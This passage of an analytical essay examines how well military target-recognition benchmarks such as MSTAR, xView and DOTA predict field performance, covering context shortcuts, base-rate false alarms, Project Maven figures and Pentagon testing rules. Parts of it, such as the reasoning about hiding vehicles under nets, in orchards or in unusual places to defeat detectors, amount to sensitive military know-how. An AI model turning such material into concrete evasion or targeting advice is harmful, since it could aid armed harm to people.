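where A and B are the two boxes and the bars stand for area. Suppose a car is 15 pixels long and 6 wide, and the detector draws a box of the right size 5 pixels too far forward. The boxes share 60 of the 120 pixels that they cover together, so the IoU is 0.5, the usual pass mark. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and papers usually report its mean over the classes.

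Searching a scene gives a program many more chances to be wrong than classifying a single image. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues, 2016) describes aerial images of 32,716 cars in Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the United States. The team's network judged whether a small image had a car at its centre, and was right 99.14 percent of the time. The team then moved it in steps of eight pixels across ten scenes in Utah, each 307 metres on a side. Each scene had more than 50,000 positions, so a classifier that erred at 1 percent of them would make over 500 mistakes per scene before neighbouring answers were merged. After merging, the network found 250 of the 260 cars in the ten scenes, which covered about one square kilometre in total, and drew 20 wrong or duplicate boxes.

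### What xView and DOTA contain

xView came out of the US defence establishment. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, were mostly staff of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They took the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar places on several continents from public databases, checked by eye that each place contained relevant objects, and drew an outline around it. They then laid a one-kilometre grid over the outlines and kept every square that an outline touched. Each square is an image about 3,000 pixels wide.

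DOTA is a Chinese-led academic project. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which has 2,806 images and 188,282 objects in 15 classes. Ding, Xue and colleagues expanded it to version 2.0 in *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021), again starting from places of interest such as airports and harbours around the world.

| | xView | DOTA-v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | WorldView-3 satellites | Google Earth images, Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 satellites, aircraft over Rotterdam |
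| Ground distance between pixels | 0.3 m | 0.1 to 4.5 m |
| Images | 1,413 | 11,268 |
| Labelled objects | About 1 million | 1,793,658 |
| Classes | 60 | 18 |
| Tiles in the first tests | 300 pixels wide, no overlap | 1,024 pixels wide, overlapping by 200 |
| Share of objects in each part | Training 59.2%, validation 20.8%, test 20.0% | Training 15.0%, validation 4.5%, two test sets 19.7% and 60.8% |

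Detectors can't process a whole scene at once, so researchers cut it into tiles and combine the results. A typical Gaofen-2 image in DOTA measures 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, covers about 530 square kilometres and makes 1,224 tiles. At the error rate of the Utah scenes, a detector would draw about 11,000 wrong boxes on such an image, although much of the ground would probably be emptier than in those scenes. Objects cover only 0.3 percent of the pixels in DOTA's Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 images.

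Neither xView nor DOTA has a class for tanks, artillery or armoured vehicles. The xView class "tank car" is a railway wagon. The classes closest to military use are aircraft, helicopters, helipads, hangars, ships and trucks, and neither dataset separates military examples from civilian ones. Helicopters and helipads are also very rare in DOTA-v2.0, which has 893 helicopters (0.05 percent of its objects) and 611 helipads, against 1.24 million small vehicles. Between DOTA versions 1.5 and 2.0, the total image area grew more than sixfold, but the number of helicopters rose by only 60.

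*Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the largest classes in xView have hundreds of thousands of objects and the smallest fewer than 1,000. Lam and colleagues guaranteed only that each part of the split would have at least five objects of each class. If a class had just five in the test set, missing one would lower its recall by 20 percentage points.

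### How the surroundings can give an object away

Ships are on water, aircraft are on aprons and runways, and cars are on roads or in rows in car parks. These regularities could help a detector find barely visible objects, or lead it to report objects that aren't there. Lam and colleagues observed that the classes their first detector found best tended to be large and to have uniform surroundings, and they noted that most planes stand on runways that look much alike. The detector's average precision was 61 to 67 percent on large planes, depending on how they prepared the tiles, and 36 to 41 percent on small cars, the second most numerous class. Since planes are both bigger and on plainer ground than cars, these scores don't separate the effect of size from that of background.

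The way both teams chose their images could strengthen the link between objects and places. If dataset builders keep an airfield only when they see aircraft there, the dataset will contain few empty airfields, and a detector that tends to predict a plane on every apron will seldom be penalized. Ding and colleagues saw a version of this problem in the first DOTA, which is dominated by Google Earth images they had picked for containing many objects. They added large satellite images partly to supply more empty ground.

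On the 15 original classes, the best baseline detector averaged 73.8 percent on version 1.0 and 68.7 percent on version 1.5, which has the same images but adds labels for tiny objects. On version 2.0, which adds new images, it averaged 56.8 percent. Emptier scenes probably explain some of the last drop, but the new images also introduced new sensors, resolutions and places.

Crowding is another possible cue. Storage tanks, ships and small vehicles are the most tightly packed classes in DOTA, so a detector may learn that a car usually has another car beside it. A single vehicle under trees would lack that cue.

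The split between training and test images also matters, because neighbouring squares of one port can share the same quays, soil and sunlight. Lam and colleagues divided xView image by image, which could put one such square in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* reports fewer than 200 scenes in xView, or more than seven images per scene, and describes a split by scene, which would keep neighbours together. The two descriptions conflict, so anyone who relies on xView scores should check the images' locations first.

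Xia and colleagues split DOTA at random by whole image so that the training and test images would be similar. They recorded each image's coordinates and time to avoid duplicates, but different images of the same harbour could still end up in both sets. Other researchers cannot check for this in version 2.0 because Ding and colleagues did not release the locations, which they considered insignificant for visual object recognition. Pooling the overlapping tiles cut from the images and splitting them at random also puts near-identical views in both sets, as in MSTAR.

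### Experiments that vary the context

Mundhenk and colleagues tested whether a car's surroundings help a network recognise it. Each image covered 38 metres of ground, with the candidate in the middle. They masked the margins to different widths and trained a separate network for each width. Accuracy was already high when little of the surroundings was visible, rose until the network could see a square 29 metres wide, and then fell slightly. They concluded that context matters mainly in the 1 or 2 percent of cases where the car is partly hidden or hard to see, and that distant objects may mislead the network.

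Context was likely to help on this dataset, which was deliberately filled with boats, trailers, bushes and air-conditioning units that resemble cars. But its cars were 24 to 48 pixels long. In a Gaofen-2 image, a car is about six pixels long and a T72's body about nine by four, so the surroundings could matter much more there. Like the background-only controls on MSTAR, the experiment measures how much information is available in the surroundings, not how far a network trained on whole images relies on it.

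Li, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, started from the premise that small objects often can't be identified by their appearance alone. One of their examples is an object that only its surroundings identify as a ship rather than a vehicle. Their network, LSKNet, applies two filters in sequence, the second with gaps between the cells it reads, so that it covers a wide area cheaply. The width of the area that the pair covers is

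RF = k₁ + d₂ · (k₂ − 1)

where k₁ and k₂ are the widths of the filters and d₂ is the spacing of the second one. A filter 5 cells wide followed by one 7 cells wide with a spacing of 3 covers 5 + 3 × 6 = 23 cells. At each position in the image, the network then learns how much weight to give the narrower and the wider result.

The gains on DOTA-v1.0 were small. Mean average precision was 80.80 percent with filters 11 cells wide, 80.94 with 23 and 80.84 with 39. Having the network select between the narrow and wide results raised the score at 23 cells to 81.31. These figures are weak evidence that context matters little. LSKNet stacks many such blocks and shrinks the image between groups of them, so even the version with the narrowest filters covers a wide area of the image by its last layer.

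LSKNet's designers expected small objects to benefit from wide filters, but *Poly Kernel Inception Network for Remote Sensing Detection* (2024) warns that these filters bring in noise around such objects. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* (2024) argues that context is especially reliable in aerial images because objects lie on one plane and rarely hide each other. Its detector represents the background using CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

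Experiments that remove or move objects in xView or DOTA images to see how a trained detector reacts are hard to find, so there is little direct evidence that detectors misuse context on these two datasets. The nearest results come from other images. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) reports that heat maps of a detector for street scenes highlighted the road in front of vehicles instead of the vehicles, though heat maps have proved unreliable on MSTAR. *ContextShift* (2026) offers a better method, a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings but not the object.

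"Background bias" sometimes refers to a different problem in this field. Varga and Zell (2021) showed in *Tackling the Background Bias in Sparse Object Detection via Cropped Windows* that when objects are sparse, as in drone images, the large area of empty ground biases a detector towards the background. They reduced this bias by training on cropped windows. However, windows cut around objects would contain fewer empty roads and aprons, so this training might strengthen the link a detector learns between an object and its usual surroundings.

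### Training in one region and testing in another

Xia and colleagues trained the same detector on DOTA and on UCAS-AOD, a smaller set of overhead images of planes and cars, then tested each version on both datasets. The table gives the mean average precision over the two classes.

| Trained on | Tested on UCAS-AOD (%) | Tested on DOTA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCAS-AOD | 89.4 | 53.6 |
| DOTA | 76.2 | 60.5 |

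The detector trained on UCAS-AOD lost 36 points when tested on DOTA, but most of that loss reflects DOTA's difficulty. A detector trained on DOTA itself scored only seven points higher there, and two points higher on small vehicles. A fair measure of the loss from changing datasets compares two detectors on the same test images, one trained on similar data and one on different data.

In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained networks to mark shadow pixels in overhead images of three US cities, leaving out one city at a time. Leaving out the test city lowered mean IoU by 3.5 to 7.8 points across four network designs. A significant gap remained when they increased the training set from 225 to 900 images. They found the same pattern for building outlines. Six of the eight methods they tried for adapting networks to new places lost more accuracy, on average, than ordinary training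 did.

*GridTracer* (2021), which maps power lines and pylons, also did poorly in a third region after training on two. For vehicles, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, describe failure in new regions as a significant problem. Two of them work at the US Army's research laboratory. With cheaper, less detailed labels from the new region, their method raised average precision by 4 to 23 percent over a detector trained only on the original region. The wide range suggests that the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the two regions.

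Accuracy doesn't always fall much in a new region. When Mundhenk and colleagues left Utah out of training, their network labelled 98.89 percent of the Utah images correctly, compared with 99.14 percent for a network trained and tested on all six places. The two figures come from different test images, but the loss looks small, perhaps because the cars were large and sharp. In the camera-trap study, Beery and colleagues found that programs that locate animals generalized better to new places than programs that only classify them.

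None of these experiments isolates the effect of context, because images from a new region also differ in lighting, season and the objects themselves, such as the size of the cars or the shape of the roofs.

### When context is evidence

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) points out that older vision systems often modelled context explicitly, as an asset that separates objects which otherwise look the same. Researchers began to treat it as a possible flaw when deep networks started to pick up such links on their own. Both views can be right, and a simple calculation shows when. If an object's appearance doesn't depend on where it is, then

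odds of a vehicle = (odds of a vehicle in this kind of place) × (how many times likelier these pixels are if a vehicle is there)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 tiles of road contains a vehicle but only 1 in 100,000 tiles of orchard does. If a blurred shape is 200 times more likely to appear in a tile with a vehicle than in one without, the odds that a vehicle is present are about 2 to 1 on the road but 1 to 500 in the orchard. Using context is therefore correct for counting traffic, because a detector without it would have to treat the two shapes alike and either miss the car on the road or report thousands of bushes as vehicles.

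Suppose a detector has learned that about 1 in 100,000 orchard tiles contains a vehicle, and a crew then hides its vehicles in an orchard. Even a sharp image that is 10,000 times more likely with a vehicle than without one gives odds of only about 1 to 10 that a vehicle is there, so the detector misses a clearly visible vehicle. If 1 in 100 orchard tiles now contains a hidden vehicle, the correct odds are about 100 to 1. The detector still weighs the image the same way, but its estimate of how often vehicles are in orchards is out of date. A vehicle in a barn is harder to detect because no pixels show it, which leaves only context.

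A detector may link trucks to red soil because most of its training images of trucks came from one region. This shortcut can fail in other regions even when nobody is trying to hide a truck. A vehicle's surroundings are useful context if their link to the vehicle holds wherever the detector will be used, but they become a liability if an opponent can break that link by parking somewhere else.

### A test that separates useful context from a shortcut

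A researcher could train two detectors on the same images, giving one whole tiles and the other only the few metres around each candidate object. The researcher would then test both on new images from the training regions, images from regions left out of training, and images from those new regions in which the objects stand in unusual places. Recall should be compared at the same number of false alarms per square kilometre, because otherwise a detector could gain recall by reporting more boxes. The invented results below show two ways the detector trained on whole tiles might behave.

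| Test | Narrow view (%) | Wide view, lasting link (%) | Wide view, shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training regions | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| New regions, usual places | 60 | 70 | 58 |
| New regions, unusual places | 58 | 40 | 56 |

Both versions of the wide view gain ten points in the training regions, so they look the same on an ordinary benchmark. In new regions, the version that relies on the shortcut loses its gain, while the version that relies on the lasting link keeps it. In the last test, the lasting link makes the detector better at finding vehicles on roads but much worse at finding vehicles parked in a field to avoid attention, so a military user would need the results for both.

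The images for the last test should ideally show real vehicles parked off the road. If a researcher pastes the vehicles in instead, the comparison also needs a control like Xiao and colleagues', with vehicles pasted onto other stretches of road. Researchers can also replace an aircraft in the image with the surrounding concrete and count how often the detector still reports a plane.

It also helps to record how the detector fails. *ContextShift* distinguishes between a detector that forms fewer candidate boxes in unfamiliar surroundings and one that forms them but gives them lower confidence. An operator can recover some of the vehicles missed because of low confidence by lowering the threshold, although this also produces more false alarms. Lowering the threshold cannot recover vehicles for which the detector formed no box.

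## What a benchmark score predicts about performance in combat

A military recognition system has to search a landscape, find the few objects worth examining, reject most of them and identify the rest. MSTAR's standard test measures only the last step, on vehicles that someone has already found and centred. A program could score 99 percent on it and still produce mostly false alarms when searching a landscape.

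### A complete recognition system

*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) described a complete system built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory shortly before the MSTAR flights. The system's radar had the same one-foot resolution as MSTAR's but a shorter wavelength. The work was part of a program to find mobile targets such as Scud missile launchers.

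The system's prescreener looks for bright spots by comparing each pixel with the ground around it. It works at a coarser one-metre resolution to save computing time, then cuts out a 37-metre square around each group of bright pixels.

A discriminator removes natural objects such as bushes. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the square until the rectangle contains as much radar energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. It then measures how much the brightness varies, how the brightest points are spread out, and how much of the energy comes from the brightest 5 percent of pixels. A vehicle concentrates its energy in fewer points than a bush does.

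Most buildings and bridges pass these checks, so the classifier has to reject them. It compares each object with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 of each. If no image has a correlation of at least 0.7 with the object, it labels the object clutter. Otherwise it chooses the vehicle type that matches best.

Novak and colleagues ran the system on five square kilometres of ground without targets and on 339 images of targets, 162 of them camouflaged.

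| After this step | False alarms per km² | Uncamouflaged targets still detected (%) | Camouflaged targets still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 30 | 100 | 82 |
| Discriminator | 3 | 100 | 75 |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 100 | 70 |

The perfect scores came from the same uncamouflaged images used to train the system and set its thresholds, so they are not a real test. The camouflaged targets are closer to what a user would face. The classifier correctly named 85 percent of those detected, but the whole system found and correctly named about 60 percent of all the camouflaged targets. The prescreener alone missed 18 percent. A chip test can't measure these misses, because chips are made only where someone already knows there is a vehicle.

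The false-alarm figure comes from only five square kilometres. At 0.3 per square kilometre, that area would contain one or two false alarms. Even if there had been none, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6 per square kilometre. A town has many more man-made objects and would probably produce more false alarms.

### Base rates

How far an operator can trust an alert depends on how many of the objects that the system examines are real targets. If there are T targets and N other objects, and the system accepts a fraction s of the targets and a fraction f of the rest, then

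share of alerts that are right = s·T / (s·T + f·N)

Suppose a prescreener sends 10,000 detections to the next step, and 100 of them are real targets. If that step accepts 95 percent of the targets and 1 percent of everything else, it produces 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 49 percent of its alerts are correct. The table shows results for the same system with other numbers of targets.

| Real targets among 10,000 detections | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right (%) |
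|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91 |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9 |

A researcher who tests on equal numbers of targets and non-targets would get the results in the first row, while an operator searching a large area for a few vehicles might get those in the last row.

With 100 targets, the system would have to accept no more than about 0.11 percent of the other objects for 90 percent of its alerts to be right. If a system makes no errors on n independent examples, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 2,800 non-targets with no false alarms. MSTAR's standard test has no non-target class. Treating its truck and bulldozer as non-targets would give 548 test chips, but they show only two vehicles.

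When Hu and colleagues' classifier detected about 90 percent of the targets, it also accepted 8 percent of the chips of that truck and bulldozer as targets. If all 9,900 non-targets were as hard to reject, the classifier would raise 792 false alarms against 90 correct alerts, so about one alert in ten would be right. This estimate is too pessimistic for open country, where most detections are bushes or rocks, but less so for a road full of trucks.

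Unequal numbers of each vehicle type cause the same problem. MSTAR's test set has between 195 and 587 chips per class, whereas an army's supply route may carry a hundred trucks for every tank. Suppose a classifier that correctly labels 99 percent of each type examines 1,000 trucks and 10 tanks. If it mistakes the other 1 percent of trucks for tanks, it labels 10 trucks and about 10 tanks as "tank". Its accuracy is still 99 percent, but about half of its tank reports are wrong.

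A paper is more useful if it includes a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier gives each label to each type of vehicle. Users can then combine those rates with how often they expect to encounter each type. But the result depends on the error rates, which may have been measured on vehicles standing on the same kind of grass as in the training images.

### An opponent who adapts

An opponent can move into the conditions where a system fails, whereas the mix of conditions in a test set is fixed. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 50 percent under nets. On a test in which a tenth of the vehicles are under nets, it scores 90.5 percent. If the opponent learns that nets work and puts every vehicle under one, the same classifier's accuracy drops to 50 percent.

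Worst-group accuracy, which Sagawa and colleagues used for birds on the wrong background, is therefore closer to what a military user needs than average accuracy is, but it covers only the groups in the test. Novak and colleagues included camouflage in their test. MSTAR's public image chips vary in equipment, turret position and scene, but they include no comparable set of vehicles hidden under nets.

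An opponent can defeat a network that relies on the ground around a tank without knowing about this reliance. A routine move from grass to a gravel yard removes the grass that the network associates with the tank, as effectively as a deliberate countermeasure would.

### Whether the ranking of methods survives

A benchmark score that doesn't predict accuracy in the field might still show which of two methods would do better there. Studies of photographs give some support to this. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. But gains in accuracy on the old test images came with larger gains on the new ones, so years of competition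 on the old images had produced real progress.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to larger changes in the data. Across many network designs, training settings and amounts of training data, accuracy on familiar images correlated strongly with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The correlation held for satellite images and camera-trap photographs, which are closer to military imagery than ImageNet is. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue images.

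One difficulty in applying this to MSTAR is that the correlation is useful only if the networks' scores differ. ConvNeXt-Small and SARATR-X both score 99.1 percent on the standard test, so the test doesn't rank one above the other. Even if the chips were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, so many of the differences between published records are too small to mean much.

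The ranking of networks can also change with the scene. HDANet trailed both SARATR-X and ConvNeXt on the standard test but beat both in new scenes. On ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' tests but lost to it in Shaya's, which used a different training recipe.

These are only three networks, and their order could be the reverse of one that holds across fifty. Liu and colleagues tested ten, so someone could calculate the correlation between their standard and new-scene scores. But ten is still few, and one training recipe per network would leave out much of the variation in Shaya's results.

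A shortcut can reverse a ranking of networks, as an invented example shows. Suppose each network labels a chip correctly if it recognises either the vehicle or the ground, and that it recognises each independently of the other.

| Network | Recognises the vehicle (%) | Recognises familiar ground (%) | Score on familiar ground (%) | Score on new ground (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 99.0 | 90 |
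| B | 97 | 50 | 98.5 | 97 |

A researcher choosing by benchmark score would pick A, which is worse at recognising vehicles. The photograph studies suggest that such misrankings are uncommon, perhaps because networks that are better at using backgrounds are also better at using objects. They could happen more easily on MSTAR, where the ground alone is enough for 73 percent accuracy.

The size of an advantage can also change from one step of a system to the next. Novak and colleagues compared images that combined several polarisations with images that used only one. The combined images were better at every step, by 17 points after the prescreener, 18 after the discriminator and 46 after the classifier, where they gave a detection rate of 70 percent for camouflaged targets, against 24 percent for the single-polarisation images. Anyone who had compared only the prescreeners would have badly underestimated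 the final difference.

### The Air Force test of 2021

There are few public figures on how well recognition software performs for the military, and some have changed in retelling. The best known comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that he described a test in which an experimental target recognition program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time.

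The 90 percent in the headline was the program's reported confidence in its answers, so the case doesn't show accuracy falling from 90 percent on a benchmark to 25 percent in the field. It shows that the program's confidence was far higher than its accuracy, a fault that AdaptSAPS's scoring penalises. A well-calibrated program with the same accuracy would have reported about 25 percent confidence, and an operator could have ignored its answers.

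Simpson blamed the training data. The program had first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his remarks don't establish which mattered most, though Shaya's results make the change of angle a plausible cause. Defense One's account doesn't mention the background. The missiles' surroundings may have changed too, but nobody has shown that the program relied on them.

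Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions". The original account describes a test of an experimental program and doesn't give the number of images, the kinds of error or how it defined "accurate". The account is better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it happens.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon's Project Maven uses machine learning to find objects of military interest in drone, satellite and other images. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began.

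Later figures, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, are lower. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of the report, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, or about 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times gives the same 84 and 60 percent as accuracy on objects in general, not just tanks, and puts Maven below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

The 80 and 60 percent figures probably involved different objects and sensors, so the drop doesn't show that Maven got worse. None of these reports gives a false-alarm rate. A system that finds 60 percent of tanks could be very useful with one false alarm a day, but might not be with a thousand.

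Snow would probably hurt a network that had learned to associate tanks with bare ground, but it also covers the tank, lowers its contrast and may hide it from the camera altogether. The soldiers' accuracy in snow would help separate these explanations. If it dropped to 40 percent, most of Maven's loss would probably come from images that contain too little information. If it stayed near 84 percent, Maven would be failing on vehicles that people could still recognise, and reliance on the background would become a serious possibility. Neither account gives that figure or reports an experiment on the background, so the case doesn't show that Maven relies on the background.

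### Cases from 2026

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate with no published test behind it, but it agrees with the direction of Novak and colleagues' 1993 results, and Matviyuk would gain from giving a higher number. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open, and says his company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

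After a US missile killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the target. Former military officials blamed old data that people had entered, according to Air Force Times, and a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder also cites failures in the target databases. On these accounts, the error came from out-of-date coordinates, not from a classifier mistaking a school for a barracks. Even perfect image recognition wouldn't have corrected the coordinates unless someone had used it to check the site again.

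A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian specialists found a small computer and software in the wreckage. After operators had sent the drone towards the station, the software appeared to choose the target, probably the propane tanks, by visual recognition. It may have recognised the target as intended. There is no accuracy figure for it, and no sign that the background misled it.

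None of the public cases shows that a fielded system failed because it had learned to rely on the background. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because showing one would require the controls that Shaya and others ran on MSTAR, and armed forces have little reason to publish such results about their own weapons.

### What the rules require of testing

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current published version dates from 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and evidence that they work as intended in realistic operational environments against adversaries who adapt. It also requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational testing. The directive sets no minimum accuracy, so testers have to decide what is good enough for each weapon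 and use.

MSTAR's standard test meets hardly any of the requirements for a realistic test of a radar recogniser. Such a test would use ground, vehicles and viewing angles that the recogniser's developers hadn't seen, and would include civilian traffic in roughly the proportions expected where the weapon will operate. An opposing team would be free to hide vehicles and to change its methods after seeing what works. Testers would count false alarms per square kilometre searched. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1, they would need to search about 30 square kilometres without a false alarm, six times the area that Novak and colleagues used.

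Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive doesn't cover the science and technology phase, which includes early prototypes and field experiments. After that phase, weapons subject to the directive's senior review need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for urgent military need.

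Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside that review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. If the present definition excludes such software, a recogniser could influence many strikes without the review that a drone carrying the same program would need.

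On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There seem to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on the same dispute, including a defense bill that would write some of the directive's testing procedures into law.

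The Pentagon is also pushing to move faster. On 30 September 2026 a memorandum created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office in charge will try a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Rapid testing isn't necessarily worse, since frequent trials with operators could expose a shortcut sooner than one large trial at the end. But tests on new terrain would be easy to cut, because reaching and imaging it takes time.

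### What benchmarks are for

A public benchmark such as MSTAR lets groups without a radar or a tank compare algorithms on the same images, cheaply and repeatably. Researchers who use it could fairly say that nobody built it to certify a weapon. Operational testing should determine whether a weapon is fit to use, and the directive's exemption for laboratory work reflects the same distinction. Nothing in the public record shows an armed force approving a weapon because of its MSTAR score.

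Dudgeon's 1998 report describes target recognition as a range of problems, from finding a known target on uniform ground to recognising partly hidden vehicles among many man-made objects. He considered problems near the easy end solvable with the template matching of the time, provided that the target stood out and the resolution was good enough. MSTAR's standard test, with its centred vehicles on grass, is near that end. On this view, a score of 99 percent is a sensible result on an easy problem, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that a system can solve hard ones.

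Dudgeon also warned in the same report that running algorithms over large datasets may give little insight into situations missing from the data. He wanted models that could estimate the limits of performance as conditions change, partly because building sensors, collecting images and testing programs on them is slow and expensive. According to a June 2025 essay reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Defense Department still doesn't appear to be developing the tools to assess or predict the accuracy of its AI systems. This claim is hard to check because the essay's original publisher is unclear and much of the work would be secret.

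The defence of benchmarks works well against the charge that MSTAR should have predicted combat results, but less well for the comparisons that MSTAR was supposed to make possible. A test can't rank networks if many of them score 99 percent, and it may rank them wrongly if they can raise their scores by recognising the grass around the target. Operational testing might catch a bad choice later, but only after developers have spent years on it, and a better method may already have been rejected because of its benchmark score.

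Dudgeon recommended a standard set of nested problems of increasing difficulty, which would let researchers report how hard a problem a method can handle instead of a single score on the easiest one. ATRNet-STAR's fixed tests are a step towards this because they vary the scene, angle, band and polarisation. However, they mostly vary these one at a time, and every image chip shows a vehicle from a known list.
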